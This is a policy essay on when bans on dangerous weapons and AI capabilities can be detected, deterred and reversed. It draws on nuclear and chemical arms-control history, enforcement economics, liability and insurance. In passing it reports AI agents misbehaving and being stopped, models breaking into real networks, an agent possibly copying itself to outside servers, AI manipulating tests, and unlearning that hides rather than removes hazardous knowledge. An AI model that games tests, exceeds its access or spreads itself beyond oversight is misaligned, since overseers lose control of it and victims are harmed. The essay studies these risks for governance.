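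The Soviet case shows how long a ban on possession can go unenforced when nobody has the right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but ran a large secret program anyway. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992. The breach came many years before any possible war, so H was long, but the detection lag was long enough to take up all of it.

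Bans on an act left no such margin. The CTBTO, which monitors the nuclear test ban, detects explosions through a worldwide network of stations. Its *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that more than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's 2006 test, although the network was only 60% complete. Two weeks later, a station in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, which proved that the explosion was nuclear. The network was much faster by 2017. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that governments received the data immediately, the first automatic analysis after about an hour and an expert-reviewed bulletin two days later.

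These detections were fast, but they came after the event. Even the six days' notice North Korea gave of its 2006 test was not enough time for anyone to stop it. Fast detection was still useful because a single underground test kills nobody. A state usually needs several tests to develop its weapons, so detecting the first can give early warning of the others.

When UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that someone had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops, the victims were already dead or injured. Iraq continued its poison gas attacks for four more years.

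The six failures cannot show how often detection works, because a state that gave up a secret program when it expected inspectors to find it would leave no case to list. The failures do show that an early breach is not always detected early. The bans on possession offered years of potential warning, but North Korea's was the only breach that outsiders detected with most of that time left.

### The 1963 dispute over inspections

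The United States and the Soviet Union once came close to banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections the ban would require. Instruments could detect a tremor from far away but could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site.

The United States and the Soviet Union revised their proposed numbers of inspections for years. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send spies. Late in 1962 the two sides disagreed about what an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said in two informal conversations without an interpreter. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said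 eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of arms control under President Kennedy.

In January 1963 the two countries held ten meetings on the subject and exchanged technical details. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and then ended the talks on January 31. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. A newspaper report from April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a further Western offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused any inspections.

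A rough calculation shows how much the choice between three and seven visits mattered. Suppose instruments left 100 tremors a year unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors picking sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven, so neither number would offer much assurance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27% and 53%. The four extra visits would therefore help much more against a series of tests than against a single one. Real inspectors would have done better than this by visiting the most suspicious sites first.

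No one could calculate whether 27% was enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, but how well this could hide a test depended on uncertain assumptions. Opponents of a ban emphasized how well it might work, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep everything else about the test secret.

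The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not check. This removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, and American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests that same August.

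### Applying the condition to AI

For AI, as for nuclear material, H depends on how far the work has got. A developer that has ordered chips but not installed them is probably months from a dangerous model. One halfway through training may be weeks away. The owner of a finished model can copy and use it within hours. If regulators copied the IAEA's approach, they would inspect empty data centers occasionally, training runs often, and finished models continuously.

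Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days and its product is dangerous the day it finishes. If governments need 30 days to decide and respond, inspections every 60 days that never miss a run will always find it in time. If the run can only be noticed after training ends, then H, the time between the first chance to notice and the danger, falls from 90 days to less than one. Even daily inspections would then be too late for governments to respond.

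Those 30 days may be optimistic. After the IAEA's finding on North Korea, the Security Council took 40 days just to call for compliance. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Companies can act much faster on their own computers. AISI's staff, for example, stopped their misbehaving agents within an hour of an alert. For a finished model, a response is likely to meet the condition only if someone has prepared it in advance and can carry it out immediately.

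H also shrinks over time. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, the run that took 90 days takes 45 days six months later and about 22 days after a year. With inspections still 60 days apart and 30 days still needed to respond, the chance of acting in time falls from 100% to 25% and then to zero. This assumes that the developer repeats the same run on more chips instead of starting a bigger one. Better training methods would shorten the time further.

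An AI treaty that fixed its threshold and inspection interval in the text would soon stop giving enough warning. The IAEA could leave its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium unchanged for over twenty years, but AI models released only months apart got opposite results on AISI's hardest hacking test. The treaty would need a way to revise its threshold and interval every few months without new ratification.

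Daley writes that negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. These choices correspond closely to the IAEA's significant quantity, detection probability and detection time. Daley also raises questions that have no good nuclear equivalent, such as how to count a run split across several countries, and when better training methods make the agreed threshold obsolete.

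Governments could also save time by deciding on their response before they need it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the U.S. and China agree in advance on early warning signs and on the development steps they would slow or pause when the signs appear. The suggested signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing. Acting on these signs would lengthen H, because they appear before the dangerous capability does, and agreeing on the response in advance would shorten R.

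Earlier signs are also less reliable. A jump in a company's computing use may mean that it has more customers. If an agreement accepted the IAEA's 5% limit on false alarms and covered 100 harmless training runs a year, its inspectors would have about five false alarms to investigate each year. If each one automatically triggered a pause, the companies involved would soon press their governments to weaken the rule.

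Negotiators can also lengthen the warning time by choosing what to ban. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles targeted weapons with flight times of less than ten minutes because they left so little warning, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*. Slower missiles were no less destructive but gave more warning. An AI agreement could similarly focus on developments that would shorten everyone's time to react, such as AI systems that train their own successors without human review.

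### Warning as an alternative to a cap

A cap on AI capabilities would require each country to give something up. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would both keep developing AI but would declare to each other in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. An undeclared or unmonitored run above that amount would be a violation. Laboratories and data center operators would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

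Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap but a useful one, since it reduces the harm from surprise without asking either country to stop. It also makes the condition easier to meet. Under a cap, R includes the time needed to persuade or force a rival to halt, which took years with North Korea and never fully succeeded. A country that only wants warning can respond without its rival's consent, by patching its networks, tightening its security or speeding up its research. These responses help against an attack by the rival, but they help much less against the danger that the rival loses control of its own model, because the warned country would still have no right to stop the run.

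Both countries must also want the bargain. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if both fear that a surprise would set off an expensive emergency effort to catch up. A country that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to give warning, though the country behind would welcome it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. An American government that shared this view would probably be suspicious even of an agreement that slowed nobody down.

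The two governments are at least talking about AI, which was one of the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The institute also objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the arms-control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit it. This is a better argument against caps than against warning. The institute itself describes the contest as one over inputs such as computing power and chip factories, and a warning agreement would monitor some of these inputs without limiting them.

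Daley's main doubt is about what the monitoring would reveal. A large cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and the military at once. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. From this they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Even a series of short compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyze them again years later with better AI.

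Better monitoring technology might therefore make an agreement harder to reach. A country that fears spying restricts what it will share, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country point to this uncertainty and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. This happened in the test ban negotiations, when Khrushchev called more than three inspections a year spying.

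As a partial remedy, Daley wants the monitoring system to separate its finding on compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of such information in six small verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against the intelligence services of a major power. Daley also recommends joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent two decades on such testing for the nuclear test ban, and no AI threshold would stay relevant for that long.

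The history of arms control supports starting with modest demands, such as declarations and remote monitoring. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that oversight in arms control often, though not always, increases with the danger of the weapon. It concludes that rules based on AI capabilities are most feasible if they rely on more compliance mechanisms rather than more intrusive inspections. Panda and McKeon observe that technology has limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

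However, the checks that are easiest to agree on may not be fast enough. A declaration gives months of warning, but only if the country making it is honest. A dishonest country would leave its run off the register, and its rival would have to find the run by other means before it finished. As Daley writes, a system that detects a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants chips to report on their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. These measures are more intrusive than a register, so they would bring back much of the dispute over spying that made warning more attractive than a cap.

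## What the time of detection does to deterrence

A ban works best when nobody breaks it. Whether the threat of punishment achieves this depends partly on when a breach would be detected. If a breach is detected late, the violator may be unable to pay for the damage, while other governments may not care enough to punish one that is detected very early.

### The gain and the expected penalty

In the standard economic model, a company breaks a rule if its gain is greater than the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times the sanction. Suppose a breach is worth $10 million to a company and half of violators pay a $15 million fine. The expected penalty is $7.5 million, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks the rule.

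If a breach does harm h and the violator is caught with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary. For example, if the authorities catch half of all violators, the fine for a breach that does $20 million of harm would be $40 million. Jeremy Bentham had essentially this idea in 1789. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a government can save on inspectors by raising the fine. A 10% chance of paying $100 million deters a company that is indifferent to risk just as much as a 50% chance of paying $20 million. The saving ends when the fine reaches the most the violator can pay.

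A fine of h/p works like a price. A company that gains more than the harm it causes will pay the fine and go ahead, which counts as a good result in the model. A red line forbids the act whatever the benefit, so its sanction must exceed g/p, where g is the most any likely violator could gain.

Testing deters less when it misses forbidden models, and also when it wrongly flags permitted ones. Suppose a regulator tests every model, and the test misses 30% of forbidden models and wrongly flags 10% of permitted ones. A developer that breaks the law pays the fine 70% of the time, but one that obeys pays it 10% of the time. Obeying saves only 60% of the fine on average, so the fine has to be two-thirds higher to deter as well as it would with a perfect test.

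Delay also weakens deterrence. The EU's draft rules would allow up to ten years for imposing a fine. To a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 million fine due in ten years is the same as a fine of about $39 million today. For AI, the probability of detection may also fall over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect for hidden chips. If it fell from 90% to 10%, the fine would have to be nine times as large to keep the expected fine the same.

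### Before the act, after the act or after harm

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) describes three moments when the law can intervene, building on Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). The law can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. It can impose an act-based sanction, which punishes a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, such as a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers. Or it can impose a harm-based sanction after harm occurs, such as a fire at the hotel.

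Refusing permission for an AI training run would be prevention. A fine for possessing a forbidden model, or for letting a model break into someone's network, would be an act-based sanction. Damages awarded to a hospital after its systems stopped working would be a harm-based sanction. When the authorities learn of a forbidden model only from the damage it does, they are too late to prevent that damage, and developers who expect such late detection will give little weight to a fine for possession.

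In Shavell's analysis, whether the state should act before or after harm depends on who knows more about the danger. If the state doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on a live wire, it does better to wait and make the owner pay for any injury. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers don't, it should act before anyone is harmed. AI developers usually know their own models better than a regulator does, which favors waiting. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking before AISI published its results. But developers may be little better than regulators at estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster, even when they know more about what it can do.

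Early intervention is also better when the violator could escape the penalty. If the police rarely catch polluters, a fence protects a reservoir better than a fine does. Someone who misuses a downloaded model on a private computer is similarly hard to catch.

The last consideration is the cost of enforcement. A fence is cheap, but a police officer in every car would be very expensive. Harm-based sanctions cost less to enforce because most dangerous acts do no harm. If an act leads to harm one time in 10,000, a regulator who punishes the act must handle 10,000 cases for every one that would reach a court after harm. A government could afford this for the few companies that train the most powerful models, but hardly for everyone who uses them.

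### A one-in-10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar harm

A company that lacks the assets to pay the full penalty or damages is judgment-proof, and the threat of having to pay deters it only partly. Shavell illustrates this with an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and is worth 50 to the person who commits it. A sanction imposed after harm occurs deters this person only if they own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50.

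The gap grows as the harm becomes larger and less likely. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and skipping a safety measure would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the authorities always detect the act, a $100 million fine equals the expected harm, and the developer can easily pay it. If they wait for the harm, the matching penalty is $1 trillion, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that is an expected loss of $5 million.

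| | Fine for the act | Penalty after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sanction if detection is certain | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| What the company then expects to lose | $100 million | $5 million |
| Matching sanction if p = 0.5 | $200 million | $2 trillion |
| What the company then expects to lose | $100 million | $2.5 million |

If skipping the measure saves $20 million, only the fine for the act deters the company. If the probability of detection, p, falls to 0.5, doubling that fine makes up for the missed cases. Doubling the penalty after harm adds no deterrence, because the company already couldn't pay the original penalty. The regulator could keep raising the fine for the act to offset a falling p until p reached 1 in 500, when the fine would equal the company's entire worth.

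That calculation sets the fine to match the expected harm. If the measure is a red line and skipping it would earn the company $10 billion, a $200 million fine is far too small. At p = 0.5 the fine has to exceed $20 billion, which the company could still pay. Below p = 0.2 it would have to exceed everything the company owns. A red line therefore needs far more reliable detection than a rule that only makes developers pay for risk. A penalty after harm would not deter the company, because its expected loss would never exceed $5 million.

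Shavell recommends prison once fines have used up a violator's wealth, but prison has a similar limit. An executive can serve at most a lifetime, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life sentence is easy to ignore.

Very large fines for early breaches can weaken the deterrent against later, more harmful ones. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the law punishes kidnapping as severely as murder, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Similarly, if the fine for possessing a forbidden model already took everything a company had, the company would lose nothing more by using the model. The fine for possession should therefore leave the company with assets it could still lose for using the model.

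### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay, so the law would have to require coverage. The insurer would charge a yearly premium based on the risk, so the company would face a regular cost before any harm occurred instead of a remote penalty afterward. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

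The insurance available is too small for the largest harms. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, the fair premium for that cover is $2 million. This raises the company's expected cost from $5 million to $7 million, still far below the expected harm of $100 million.

Trout does not think being judgment-proof is the industry's main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and could have paid $20 billion, a benchmark that reflects what insurers can cover. Many of the start-ups probably could not, although their finances have changed since. But AI could do more than $20 billion of damage, and a trillion-dollar harm would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

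Trout worries more about the race for market share and about overconfident founders, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but it seriously challenges the economic model, which assumes that a large enough expected loss will change what a company does.

Insurance may do more good through inspections than through premiums. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for breaches early, and it can refuse cover. But it has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a regulator setting a fine for the act faces the same difficulty. Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else will pay. It covers accidents but not deliberate attacks or misuse, so it would do little to enforce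 most use bans. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research, and may have a commercial interest in the question.

### Nuclear-style pools

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for an AI catastrophe, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance up to that limit. A pool of insurers can cover larger losses than a single insurer can. Trout suggests that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

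In the example, $200 billion of cover would cost at least $20 million. That is four times the $5 million the company expects to lose without insurance, but only a fifth of the expected harm. A $20 million premium alone would not deter a company that gained more than that by skipping the safety measure.

The nuclear industry's record gives more support to inspections. Nuclear insurers send engineers to power plants and share their findings with the owners. One mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. After one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute, a private body, had in effect brought about an act-based sanction.

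AI developers might watch each other in the same way if they shared the cost of a disaster. But they are fierce rivals with secrets to protect, so they might resist inspections by a body their competitors partly own.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could instead impose large punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish, when a disaster almost happens. Suppose skipping the safety measure leads to a near miss one time in 100. Damages of $10 billion per near miss would then give the company an expected loss of $100 million, which matches the expected harm. A company worth $50 billion can pay the $10 billion.

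The remedy works only if near misses are fairly common and courts hear about them. If only one act in 1,000 led to a near miss, the damages would have to be $100 billion, twice what the company is worth. They would have to be just as high if one act in 100 led to a near miss but nine out of ten near misses stayed secret. Secrecy is likely because the company often knows most about what happened, could lose $10 billion by admitting it, and usually has no legal duty to report it.

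A court would also have to decide how close a near miss came to disaster. Lawyers could argue for years, for example, about what the models that broke into Hugging Face might have done to a hospital. Trout's 2024 proposal would extend liability to some near misses, because it covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Compensation for these would still be small because little harm occurred, so most of the deterrence would have to come from punitive damages.

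### The case for liability after harm

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that governments and researchers have focused too much on preventing harm from AI and too little on what happens after it. AI systems behave in ways their developers did not plan, and some harms appear only in real-world use. No list of risks can cover these harms in advance, and nobody can reliably estimate their probability.

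This objection applies to the worked example, because the $100 million fine is right only if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The fine should be $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A court that waits for the harm can measure the damage, so it does not need the probability. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions, whereas a company that only has to meet a written safety standard can stop looking once it has met it.

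However, the deterrent effect of harm-based sanctions does depend on how likely the developer thinks harm is. If the company in the example thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million, it expects to lose only $50,000. The companies that most underestimate the danger may also move fastest and win the market, a problem both of Trout's papers discuss. The deterrent effect of a fine for the act does not depend on the developer's view of the danger, as long as the developer expects to be caught.

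Tran also says liability is hard to apply to AI. Victims may be unable to show how a system caused their injury or which of several companies is responsible, and the companies may be in different countries. An Australian mayor considered suing over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been involved in a bribery scandal. The harm was small and the victim was obvious, but it was still unclear which country's courts and laws would apply, and the case never went ahead. Tran thinks the damage from a disaster that crosses borders could exceed what any single country could handle.

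Liability after harm suits damage that is common, limited and easy to trace, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and insurers have begun to cover it. Liability is much weaker against the disasters that many red lines aim to prevent. The objection about foresight is also weaker against red lines than against detailed safety rules, because a government can ban AI systems from breaking into other people's computers without knowing what they would do once inside. Tran says only that prevention alone is not enough, which leaves room for a short list of firm bans alongside liability for everything else.

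### When the violator is a state

No court can make a powerful state pay a fine, so other governments have to punish it themselves, and they may decide that punishment would do them more harm than good. The American strategist Fred Iklé analyzed this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum, and in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state also expects the consequences to outweigh the gain.

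*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) describes the two kinds of military response to a violation that Iklé considered. In a restorative response, the wronged side returns to the position it would have had without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated.

A restorative response, which only cancels the violator's gain, deters poorly. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If cheating is worth G when undetected and is detected with probability p, the violator expects to gain (1 − p)G, which is positive unless detection is certain.

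A punitive response deters only if it is likely. Let r be the chance that other governments respond to a breach they have detected, and suppose their response cancels the gain and imposes a further loss S. Cheating brings an expected loss if prS is greater than (1 − pr)G. Because the chances of detection and response are multiplied, even excellent monitoring deters little if governments do not act on what it finds. The percentages below are invented to show how much this matters.

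| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of a response (r) | Loss needed to deter, compared with the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About a quarter of the gain |
| 90% | 20% | About 4.6 times the gain |
| 50% | 90% | About 1.2 times the gain |

The second row might describe a breach that inspectors find before it harms anyone. The third might describe one that is discovered because it has harmed people, where inspectors miss more cases but governments are angrier. In this example, later and less reliable detection deters better.

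### Why a breach without victims may go unpunished

Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate because punishment could endanger policies that seemed more important than a past evasion. World opinion would not help for long, since "memory is so short". The public would also have to see the evidence of the breach as authoritative and impartial, because governments need public support for a burdensome response.

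The later record mostly supports this pessimism. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries showed little interest in making Iraq comply. Roberts concludes that the other parties to a treaty may not form a coalition to punish a violation that does not endanger them. In the 1980s, the United States failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some governments doubted the evidence, but Roberts adds that arguing about evidence can be more convenient than acting on it. By 2001, there were few examples of violators returning to compliance without a change of regime.

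Early evidence of an AI breach would be especially easy to dispute because it might be only a test score or an odd power reading. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may not know whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. They suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to investigations, closer monitoring, temporary pauses and partial penalties. Starting gently makes some response more likely, but a violator can use each step to gain time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give a suspected state five days to answer, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the agreement's council found a violation, it could require the state to give up AI hardware, though the state might refuse.

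After harm occurs, governments usually have stronger evidence and face more public anger. The AI events of 2026 loosely fit this pattern. The Astra models' test results led only to safeguards and advice, while the intrusions into real organizations led to an EU investigation. The comparison is imperfect because no law banned the capability, while breaking into someone else's computers is widely illegal. Public anger also does not guarantee a response, as Iraq's continued gas attacks in the 1980s showed.

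Recent work on AI agreements has mostly left Iklé's question open. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude penalties from their comparison of eight proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to detect violations but not what governments should do about them. A state deciding whether to cheat will consider both detection and the response to it, though researchers can reasonably study them separately.

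### A breach that makes the violator stronger

Waiting for clear proof is most dangerous when the breach itself gives the violator power. A company that builds a forbidden model still has to obey the courts, but a state that builds one might use it to attack other countries' networks or strengthen its own defenses, and could then threaten anyone who tried to punish it. The loss S that other governments could impose would shrink as the project advanced, perhaps to nothing.

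Strong states have escaped punishment in this way before. The West stayed out when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* that the Soviet Union only had to be strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary seem not worth the risk, even if the West did not believe it would lose a war.

The Soviet Union was already strong before 1956, but a state can also gain this kind of strength from a forbidden weapon. Roberts described Iraq and North Korea as "small states made large" by their weapons of mass destruction, and warned that such weapons could deter other countries from intervening. Nobody knows whether an AI system could shift power as much. If it could, other governments would gain proof and public support for punishment as they lost the ability to punish.

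Governments could try to solve this by committing themselves in advance to act on early evidence, but they would have to make the threat believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one kind of agreement in which special features in AI chips would let states show that they were complying. If one state cheated, the others would probably stop complying too, which would make the world more dangerous for all of them. Schelling argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the country that makes it, provided the other side believes it. But a state will not believe its rivals' threat to stop complying if it expects them to avoid that danger.

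### Making the breach useless

Governments can also deter a breach without punishment, by stopping the violator before it gains anything. Suppose a state spends $5 billion on a secret training project that would be worth $50 billion if it succeeded. If other governments stop every project they detect, the state loses its $5 billion whenever they catch it, and the project stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 90%, even with no punishment. But if they detect the project only after the model is finished and copied, they can no longer take the gain away, and detection deters only if punishment follows.

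Some of the enforcement could be built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that would shut themselves down if they exceeded a computing limit, and licenses that an authority could revoke. It also proposes trade restrictions, which are a form of punishment. A shutdown would not depend on public anger, a coalition of governments or the violator's ability to pay, but it would work only if the violator could not tamper with the chip. Many of the chips already in use were not built with such controls. At a known site with older chips, inspectors could still cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable as a last resort.

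Better defenses reduce the gain from breaking a ban, even if no one detects the breach. A forbidden hacking model is worth less to a state if its targets have already fixed the flaws the model would exploit. This protection is partial, because a strong enough model may find new flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

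## What can still be undone at each stage

Early detection is most useful when someone can still reverse the breach. A developer can stop a training run within minutes, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it, even if a regulator learns of the release the same day.

| Stage | What someone can undo | Who can do it, and how fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run in progress | The rest of the run | The developer, in minutes, or an inspector who can cut the power | Saved versions of the half-trained model, and the methods |
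| Finished model kept in-house | Possession, by deleting the model | The developer, in minutes if it knows where every copy is | The code and data needed to train it again |
| Model offered as a hosted service | Access | The company that runs it, within hours | Whatever users have already obtained from it |
| Published weights | Almost nothing | The publisher can only take down its own copy | Every downloaded copy |
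| Running agent | Its further actions | Whoever controls the computers it runs on, in minutes once they decide | Accounts, files and changes it left elsewhere |
| Systems the agent or user affected | Changed settings, stolen passwords, deleted data that has a backup | The systems' owner, in days or weeks | Data that an intruder has copied |
| Injured people | Financial losses | Courts or insurers, often after years | Injuries and lost privacy |

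### Stopping, deleting and withdrawing

Developers regularly save the partly trained model during a training run so that they can restart after a hardware failure. If an inspector stops a run by mistake, the developer can resume it later and loses only time and the cost of idle chips. A developer who wants to cheat can also resume the run, so the inspector has to find the saved versions too, one of which may already have the banned capability.

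Deleting a finished model works only if the company deletes every copy. Suppose there are 20 copies on backup drives and researchers' machines, and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even if they succeed, a company that keeps its training code and data can rebuild the model in the time the original run took. Locking the model away is easier to reverse, because the company can still study it or use it for defense, but someone may steal it in the meantime.

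A government can quickly take a hosted model off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. The order worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled and the company had to obey American law. Neither would be true of a downloaded model in another country.

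The people who notice a problem with an agent can also stop it quickly if they control the computers it runs on, as AISI's staff did in July 2026. If an agent copied itself to a stranger's server, AISI would need the stranger's help, or a court order, to stop the copy.

Repair depends on whether an intruder changed data or copied it. A hospital can replace stolen passwords, reinstall its software and restore deleted records from a backup, but it cannot retrieve patient records that the intruder copied. Even if a court later awards the patients money and the responsible company can pay, someone else will still have their medical histories.

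### Published weights and close rivals

Copying a model takes far less time than building one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At one byte per parameter, the model fills about 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit internet connection can transfer in 40 minutes. A regulator that learned of a forbidden release a day later would have detected it quickly by normal standards, but could do nothing about the copies already made.

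If a company discovers within an hour that someone has stolen a copy of its model weights, it can fix the security hole, call the police and warn likely targets, but it can't disable the stolen copy.

Deleting the only copy of a model may delay its capabilities by just a few months, because rivals may be about to build something similar. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. The two tests are different, so K3.1 Pro had not necessarily caught up with the American models of July, and Moonshot says the model is still behind the best closed models. But a ban that removed only the leading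 American models in July would probably have made this level of skill unavailable for months, not years.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training, so Moonshot did not need to start again to improve the model. Anyone with K3's published weights and enough chips could in principle have done something similar.

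### Removing a capability but keeping the model

A developer whose useful model has one banned skill would prefer to remove that skill and keep the rest. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. The company said it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models could do.

Excluding the material from training had a modest effect. On Moonshot's test, a version of the model trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The exclusion removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the model's skill at these tasks probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The exclusion also did little to limit the capability available to attackers, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

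Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. The model may then refuse to discuss a subject but retain the knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), one technique cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%. But the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A regulator who tested only whether the model answered dangerous questions would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

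According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training on harmless text can bring back content that a model appeared to have forgotten. A business that adapted such a model for its customers might restore some banned knowledge without knowing it.

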